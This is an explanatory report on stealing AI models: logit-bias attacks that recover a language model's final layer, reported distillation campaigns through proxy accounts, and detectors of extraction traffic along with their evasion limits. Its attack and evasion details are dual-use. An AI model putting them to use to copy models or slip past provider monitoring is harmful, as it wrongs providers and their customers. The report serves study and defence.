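The new attack gets the signs from creases that the attacker has already collected, so it needs no extra queries. A neuron contributes to the tilt of the decision boundary only where it is on, and its direction tends to line up more closely, forwards or backwards, with the tilt on the side of the crease where the neuron is on. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 creases per neuron and exact directions, the method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, compared with 337 for the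 older method.

The researchers ran the complete attack on networks with four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. They then sent 100,000 random noise inputs to each network and its copy.

| Training pictures | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100% |
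| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

These figures do not cover real pictures, and high agreement between a copy and its victim is poor evidence that the copy's weights are right. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial recovery of the weights with training on the victim's labels. When they stopped using the victim's weights to find the signs, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the victims.

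Ito and colleagues have better evidence because they also compared the weights directly. They recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. After they scaled each neuron's list of weights to length 1, every list in the hidden layers was within 0.00001 of the original.

The attack is very expensive for such small networks. The four-layer ones have about 13,500 weights each, so the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per weight. At $0.50 per thousand queries, the lowest price Tramèr and colleagues found on Google's service in 2016, copying one would cost about $2.7 million. Training a similar network from scratch would cost almost nothing.

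### The distance from large models

A Llama model with 70 billion weights is about five million times larger than the networks in that experiment. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several other reasons why these attacks do not work on commercial language models. The attacks rely on tiny changes to the input, but a language model accepts tokens, and no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". Large models also use functions other than ReLU and components such as attention, which lets each token draw on information from others. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision or no numbers at all.

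Researchers are relaxing some of the assumptions behind these attacks. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image networks whose architecture the attacker does not know, and others have adapted the attacks to different activation functions. Ordinary image classifiers are still difficult to copy. Biswas and colleagues copied two networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs, even though the researchers had used the originals' internal values to build them.

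### The last layer of a language model

An attacker can still recover one part of a large language model, its last layer, because that layer produces many more numbers than it takes in. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, where h is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, h is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The logits therefore cannot vary independently of one another.

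Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

| Token | Its row in W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| green | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| blue | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| grey | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the three columns of logits. The third is the sum of the first two, and the column for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of them. The number of independent columns, called the rank, is 2, which is the hidden dimension, h. With a real model, the attacker sends more than h different prompts and finds that the rank stops growing at h.

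Rounding errors in real outputs distort this count, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into independent patterns and gives each a size, called a singular value. For the three columns above, the singular values are 12.5, 2.9 and 0. In a real table the surplus values are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the point where the values drop sharply. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and their result was within one of the official dimension for five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the method gave 757 instead of the official 768, and investigation showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

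SVD also recovers W, up to a linear transformation. In the example, the first two columns of logits provide a version of W in which red is (1, 3), green is (2, 1), blue is (3, 4) and grey is (0, 5). These values differ from the true weights, but in both versions blue is red plus green, and grey is twice red minus green. The recovered table equals W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, G. An attacker cannot work out G from the logits, because a model with the recovered table would give identical answers if its earlier layers multiplied the hidden state by the inverse of G.

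Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of logits, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, and a large enough bias would put any token in the top five. The difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the researchers could subtract the bias and find each token's logit relative to that of a fixed reference token. Each query measured four tokens this way, because the reference token was one of the five returned.

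With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

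OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layer with the real one. After correcting for the unknown matrix G, they found a typical error of less than 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. They did not run the full attack on the other three models, and they deleted the data they had collected.

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 262 million or 0.4% in LLaMA 65B, and nobody can run a model from that layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers before it, because those are not linear. But the hidden dimension gives competitors a clue to the total number of weights, which companies often keep secret. The attack also showed that an attacker can recover some weights exactly from a commercial model, not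 only from small test networks.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed is to stop customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not prevent it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can keep adjusting the biases until a different token is chosen, and the size of the adjustment reveals the gap between the two logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities were available. Removing logit bias would block every version in the paper, though the researchers warn that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the model picks its words, might leak the same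 information.

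## Extraction campaigns against commercial models

In the campaigns that AI companies have reported against their services, the attackers train surrogate models rather than calculate the original model's weights. The companies report millions of queries sent through thousands of accounts, while most published experiments use between a few dozen and a few hundred thousand queries. Nearly all the public data on these campaigns comes from the companies themselves.

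### What the companies counted

In one of the first disclosures of 2026, Google said that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI meanwhile sent the US Congress a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to access those models.

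On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can provide information for training a surrogate that finished answers don't contain.

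Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories buy access from proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and replace them as Anthropic bans them. In April, a White House memo reported by ASIS, an association of security professionals, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in campaigns against American models. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic alleged 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over six weeks.

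The largest numbers come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means three full months.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
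| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The six weeks covered by the June letter may overlap with the period of the later Alibaba figure, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

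OpenAI published its own case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing the models' hidden reasoning in a form the customer could see, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* gives the timeline. OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

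OpenAI's July figures average four prompts per user, whereas Alibaba's campaign averaged about 850 exchanges per account at its peak of nearly 3 million a day. OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted an extraction pattern, so the campaign it reported was not necessarily smaller. With so few extraction prompts per user, a limit on each account's traffic could miss such a campaign.

### What the counts include

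Some exchanges are not used for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges, but nobody outside the company knows how many it trained on. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests from selected customers who were using third-party coding tools.

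Zhipu's count includes more than 3 million exchanges sent over ten days in June, most of which it used to clean up material it had already extracted. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data and had Claude judge the quality of answers.

The counts can also be too low. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, so the queries came from ordinary users and would not appear as SenseTime traffic. It also says MiniMax set up a proxy service behind a shell company, and infers that the purpose was to harvest its users' conversations. Anthropic gives no number of exchanges for either laboratory in its September report.

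### Tracing accounts to a laboratory

To attribute a campaign, an investigator has to show that many accounts belong to one operation and then identify who is behind it. In February, Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. These signs are good evidence of a single operation, but a reseller with many unrelated customers could produce some of them.

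To identify the laboratories, Anthropic relied mainly on IP addresses and metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies told Anthropic they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

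Outsiders can check very little of this. They can look up staff profiles and product roadmaps, but Anthropic has not published the metadata or traffic records to compare them with. It also has not named the companies that supported its findings. The switch to a new model is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary customers also move to new models quickly.

Proxy services make attribution harder still. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. The company says in its September report that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators therefore have to attribute individual requests, not just accounts, to each laboratory. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions but does not explain how it separated Alibaba's 151 million exchanges from other traffic.

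OpenAI disclosed even less. It blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity and said it did not know whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more "for security reasons". Detailed evidence would make the attribution easier to check, but future operators could also use it to learn which traces to hide.

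The two companies' accounts support each other, since both accuse Moonshot of recovering hidden reasoning by similar methods during the same summer. But AI companies share information about these campaigns, so the accusations may not be fully independent.

Outsiders can also examine the finished models, at least those with public weights. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports on researchers who looked for signs that some of these models had "cut corners". One researcher, Joachim Schaeffer, warned that the findings needed many caveats, beginning with "there's no proof".

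Some developers have published papers describing their own distillation of commercial models. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having another OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Because anyone can read these papers, they are better evidence that distillation was common than any company's traffic count, though they do not show that anyone used fake accounts.

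### The advisory from three US agencies

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusations official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised AI companies to monitor for distillation traffic, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

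In the section on DeepSeek, the agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But nine of the twelve came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The table compares the main release dates.

| Date | American models on the list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 |
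| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February and March 2025 | Claude 3.7 | Updated V3 |
| April and May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Later versions explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek used the V3 name for several models, so "V3" could include V3.1 or V3.2. The final V3.2 came out late enough to have been trained on outputs from every model on the list. The updated R1 of May 2025 could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, although Claude Sonnet 4 had come out only days earlier.

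However, this reading conflicts with the agencies' dates. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek cannot have distilled them by the middle of the year. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or they listed some models by mistake. The advisory does not identify specific versions of V3, so it does not settle which explanation is right.

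Because of the error, the list does not show how DeepSeek built the R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025. DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available well before R1. The error also affects the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which could have used only the few models on the list that already existed in 2024.

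It is also difficult to confirm the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and Zhipu is the only laboratory it describes as targeting Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Fable when the model's safeguards hindered it and switched to models it considered less protected.

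### Terms of service, fraud and law

Distillation is not illegal, as AsiaOne states, and developers around the world use it. Providers can, however, restrict it by contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems without permission. A company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a rival model on the answers may break those terms without deceiving anyone. The provider can close the account or sue for breach of contract.

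Fraud is a more serious accusation. Anthropic says proxy services use false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the model's answers. But the proxy operator may have committed the fraud, and a prosecutor would have to show what the laboratory knew. A laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor is even further removed, and may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

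The advisory overlooks some of these differences. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot could run that model on its own servers without an OpenAI account or proxy.

Whether distillation can also be intellectual property theft is disputed. Google calls the campaign against Gemini intellectual property theft. US Commerce Department officials were more cautious, warning Chinese regulators at a July 2026 meeting in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to such theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters, and Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop.

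Anthropic says that the customer requests the laboratories relayed to it contained names, email addresses and confidential company data, and that relaying them probably broke privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms. The most clearly wronged in these cases are the laboratories' own customers, who did not know that their data was going to an American company.

### How much distillation explains

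The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge their knowledge or interests.

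Policy on chip exports depends partly on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as one way for Chinese developers to cope with the resulting shortage of computing power. If that is right, distillation weakens the restrictions. Anthropic argues instead that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips, and that Chinese progress reflects copying more than any failure of the restrictions. Anthropic has long supported those restrictions and competes with the companies it accuses of distillation.

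The scale of a campaign is a poor measure of what a model learned from it, although the agencies infer the importance of distillation from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. In the LoRD experiments, plain imitation of 64 answers raised a surrogate model's score by 14 points. In the GAD experiments, 200,000 answers raised another surrogate's score by 0.6 points, though on a different kind of test.

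A laboratory may ask nearly the same question thousands of times, discard most of the replies, or use the model to grade answers it already has. It can also get more out of a good answer than counting it once would suggest. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team could keep a useful answer from one expensive query and go on training with it.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with the collected answers and one without, and compare their scores. Only the accused laboratories have the data and models to run this test for the real campaigns. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no figures. It also says Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not estimate how much those models improved.

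Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Kimi K3 is an example. According to a company statement quoted by CyberScoop, it outperformed most of the models in its tests but still trailed Claude Fable 5, the model whose answers the agencies say helped to train it. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers worried that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will end up waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

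## Detecting extraction in query traffic

Few extraction queries look suspicious by themselves. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any customer might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. A provider therefore has to examine many queries together. It can analyze each account's queries separately, pool all accounts' queries over some period, or search for groups of accounts that behave alike.

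Two figures describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases it flags by mistake.

### One account at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early detector of extraction attacks on image classifiers. Attacks of that period made many of their queries by altering earlier pictures by a set amount, so the distances between queries bunched around a few values. The distances between ordinary customers' pictures roughly follow a bell curve.

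For each new picture, PRADA finds the most similar earlier picture that the model put in the same class and records the distance between the two. After about 100 queries, it drops extreme distances and runs the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the remaining distances fit a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold the provider chooses.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.96. It caught two attacks within 130 queries, soon after they moved from real pictures to altered ones, but took 5,560 queries to catch one that began with random noise. A model for traffic signs was harder to protect. One attack altered its pictures in such large steps that the distances between them looked ordinary, and PRADA missed it at the threshold that gave no false alarms. With a stricter threshold, PRADA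 caught the attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that sent a series of pictures of the same sign as it approached.

Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knew PRADA's threshold would have to send 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one to avoid detection. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the attacker can make images at exactly the right distances, and several simple ways of making them failed.

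SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) flags an account that sends too many pairs of similar pictures. It finds these pairs with an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The encoder learns partly from pictures designed to fool it, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that in SEAT's original tests, false-alarm rates were below 0.05% on 13 sets of ordinary pictures, and attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

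In their original form, PRADA and SEAT work poorly on text. When Liu and colleagues tested them on queries to language models, PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of ordinary users, while SEAT flagged 15.0% and 14.3% respectively. A flag was therefore almost no evidence of an attack. The methods probably fail because attackers on language models often send natural sentences or exam questions, which lack the artificial spacing of altered images.

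Both detectors also judge each account separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can keep every one of them unremarkable.

### Comparing windows of traffic

Liu and colleagues propose a detector that takes a batch of queries, called a window, and measures how far the batch as a whole differs from past ordinary traffic. The queries in a window may come from one customer or many.

An embedding model first turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A function called a kernel then gives the similarity of two embeddings:

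k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the embeddings, and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical queries score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The detector averages the results for four values of σ so that the outcome doesn't depend too much on any one value.

The next step compares a batch X of m past queries with a batch Y of n new ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

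MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The formula adds the average similarity within the past batch to the average similarity within the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. The first two averages leave out comparisons of a query with itself. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

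Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, an attacker's queries have 0.8, and an ordinary query and an attacker's query have 0.4. A window that contains only the attacker's queries scores 0.5 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the attacker sends half the queries in the window, the score drops to about 0.125, and at 5% it is about 0.001. The expected score is proportional to the square of the attacker's share, which makes diluted attacks hard to detect.

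Two batches of ordinary traffic differ a little by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues set one without any examples of attacks. They drew 1,000 pairs of batches from ordinary traffic, calculated the MMD for each pair and used the 95th percentile as the threshold. They then compared each new window with 20 ordinary batches and averaged the scores. With only one batch for comparison, ordinary windows exceeded the threshold 5.3% of the time, close to the 5% expected. Averaging made the score depend less on which batches were chosen, and false alarms fell to 0.3%.

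The main test used windows of 1,500 queries and fourteen pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The attack queries came from four extraction methods, including Model Leeching and QEDKS. MMD flagged 59.0% of windows when attackers sent 5% of the queries, 93.7% when they sent 10%, and every window when they sent 25% or more. Another method, based on each query's distance from the centre of ordinary traffic, flagged 70.5% of windows when attackers sent 5% of the queries, but had a false-alarm rate of 14.2%.

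MMD detects attacks better in larger windows. In a further test on five of the pairings, with 5% of the queries in each window coming from the attacker, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but 1.2% of windows of 100, which each held only five attacker queries.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose queries that resembled ordinary traffic, using film reviews as the task. At a 5% share, this lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70% but also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. At 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

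Contaminated reference traffic was a more serious problem. When attackers had sent 5% of the supposedly ordinary reference queries, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%, and the detector caught only 0.3% of the windows in which 5% of queries came from attackers. Those windows now matched the reference, and clean windows no longer did.

These tests are also easier than detecting extraction in a provider's real traffic. The ordinary windows were random draws from the same collection as the reference, so they contained no new topics, school holidays or sudden bursts of activity.

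### The same test on real chat logs

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested MMD on WildChat, a public log of about a million messages to ChatGPT. The log identifies users by scrambled internet addresses, so Khilar treated each address as an account. In each simulated campaign, Khilar replaced fifty ordinary accounts with attacking ones. Together, the attacking accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none sent more than a typical user.

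Khilar aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate and tested 24 weeks. MMD caught 60% of campaigns that sent computer-generated maths problems, 32% of those that sent programming tasks and 1% of those that sent instructions on many topics. It raised false alarms in 11.6% of ordinary cases, well above the 1% target. Methods that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of any type of campaign.

The high false-alarm rate comes largely from the threshold. Each week's traffic differs in size and subject from the weeks before, and most statistics change with both. When Khilar used hindsight to set a threshold that gave exactly 1% false alarms, MMD still caught 58% of the maths campaigns. A provider cannot do this in practice because it would need to know the coming week's ordinary traffic in advance.

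### Ordinary users who act alike

Any detector that searches for coordinated accounts will also find innocent groups. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. A detector can therefore single out an extraction campaign only if it looks more unusual than every innocent group active in the same week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

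In the worst case, a group of ordinary users sometimes sends exactly the queries that an extraction campaign would send. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the detector catches a fraction d of campaigns. Because the queries are the same, the detector must also flag the ordinary group a fraction d of the time. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least πd, and a provider that accepts a false-alarm rate of α can catch at most α/π of campaigns. If look-alike groups appear in one week in ten and the provider accepts 1% false alarms, no detector based on these queries can catch more than 10% of campaigns.

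If an extraction campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can detect it by accumulating evidence over time. With independent weekly scores, the best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where α is the false-alarm rate and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the score distributions with and without a campaign. For α = 1% and D = 0.5, that is about nine weeks. Halving D doubles the wait, during which the attacker keeps collecting answers.

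### Searching for groups of accounts

Khilar's own detector compares accounts with one another. It uses a list of numbers to represent the topics each account's queries return to. It then adjusts the list for what people asked about in the previous four weeks, so that an account does not look unusual for asking about a popular subject.

The detector then searches for accounts that depart from ordinary traffic in the same direction. In an early version, accounts with large departures dominated this search. When Khilar mixed in ordinary prompts, each attacking account departed less from normal, and detection of the maths campaigns fell from 85% to between 21% and 24%. An account that sends half maths and half everyday questions still leans towards maths, but less strongly, so the later version, called hollowed selection, ignores the size of each departure and compares only the directions.

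After choosing a group of accounts, the detector measures how tightly the group's queries cluster by broad topic and how many are near-duplicates. Ordinary groups often paste the same template, so the detector gives a high score to a group whose queries share a topic but include few near-duplicates. The threshold comes from scores computed on whole past weeks of traffic. Shuffling accounts between weeks would break up the groups of ordinary users that cause false alarms, making the threshold misleading.

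Khilar had tuned these steps on the same 24 weeks, so good results on those weeks are less convincing. The final test therefore ran on 17 later weeks that had not been used in the design, with every setting fixed beforehand.

| Traffic in the 17 later weeks | Flagged by the early version | Flagged by hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign of maths problems | 86% | 100% |
| Maths problems mixed half and half with ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
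| Real users' prompts with extra weight on maths | 0% | 4% |
| Ten innocent accounts running a maths benchmark | 87% | 100% |
| Ordinary traffic (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Hollowed selection was clearly better on diluted campaigns. False alarms stayed within about twice the intended 1%, though seventeen weeks is too few to measure a rate that low precisely. But the detector flagged the benign benchmark as reliably as the campaign, because it responds to coordinated shifts in topic, which can have many causes besides extraction.

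The larger weakness is that the 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window, whereas they would be 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. In larger populations, where attackers were 0.4% to 2.5% of accounts, Khilar found no detector that combined a good detection rate with an acceptable false-alarm rate. The early version still scored the attacking group above its threshold when given that group, but it no longer selected the right accounts on its own. A version that scores several candidate groups found the attackers again, but its best practical threshold gave a 5% false-alarm rate.

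A campaign that grew slowly was also hard to catch because it contaminated the past weeks of traffic used to set the threshold, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. This cut hollowed selection's detection rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends that providers keep frozen copies of older reference traffic and check whether the threshold drifts.

### What an undetected campaign can learn

Evading a detector does little for an attacker if the answers don't improve the surrogate model. Khilar trained a 360-million-parameter model on 3,000 question–answer pairs from each type of campaign and tested it on school maths problems. Pairs from the easily detected maths campaign raised its score by 10.4 points. Diluting that campaign with ordinary prompts reduced the gain to 7.6 points, and using real prompts with extra weight on maths raised the score by only 2.2 points.

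The best campaign that escaped every detector gained 4.4 points, or 42% of what the detectable one gained. Few prompts were both useful for maths and indistinguishable from a real user's, which limited its gain. Khilar similarly calculated that, against an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch, a campaign of 1,640 queries a week could add only about 51 useful maths queries over twelve weeks, beyond the 290 or so that ordinary users would send anyway.

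Stealth did not reduce the gain for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a surrogate that already had the skill. It gained 9.8 points from only 100 maths prompts, and ordinary-looking prompts worked just as well, apparently because it only had to learn the expected form of answer. The smaller model's covert gains were measured on a test of 400 problems, where 4.4 points is about 18 extra correct answers. The training answers also came from existing datasets instead of a live victim.

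### Relayed requests

A company with its own users can forward their prompts to the target model instead of inventing realistic ones. Moonshot allegedly did this to Claude for ten days through 5,380 accounts, which Khilar calculates as about six requests per account per day. Each account's traffic may therefore look ordinary in both volume and wording.

If a relaying account sends the same mixture of requests as an ordinary user, the α/π limit applies and no detector that uses only queries can distinguish the two. Real relays may be easier to detect, because one account might switch between many people's conversations or the operator might forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate relays, so this work does not show how often such patterns would reveal one.

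The far busier accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign were much easier to recognise. According to Khilar, they all used one fixed prompt, so a simple volume check or a search for repeated text might have been enough to detect them.

### Few attackers, many false flags

Attackers are such a small fraction of customers that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and its detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 45 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only about one flag in 23 is correct.

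| False-alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 45 | About 10 | 82% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five correct flags, so reducing false alarms helps far more. This arithmetic applies to detectors that flag individual accounts. Liu and colleagues' 0.3% is instead a share of windows, and the provider must still work out which customers in a flagged window are responsible.

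Social networks have long faced the same problem with fake accounts. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), most of them at Facebook, wrote that a network cannot simply disable every suspected account when doing so would wrongly block a significant number of real users. A verification challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, is milder because a real person can pass it and keep the account. Such a challenge suits API customers poorly because their requests come from software, but a provider can still ask the account holder to verify their identity before banning the account.

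The meaning of a published false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts blocked requests or banned accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic described a new set of defences. A Chinese news report on them, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, attaches the same figure to account bans. A customer who sends thousands of requests could keep working if one in a thousand were wrongly blocked, but not if their account were wrongly banned.

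### Links between accounts

A second kind of evidence can remove most false flags. If another check catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, applying it to the 1,045 flagged accounts leaves about 40 attackers and 10 innocent customers. Payment cards, internet addresses, device details and request metadata are good candidates for this check because they do not depend on what a customer asks.

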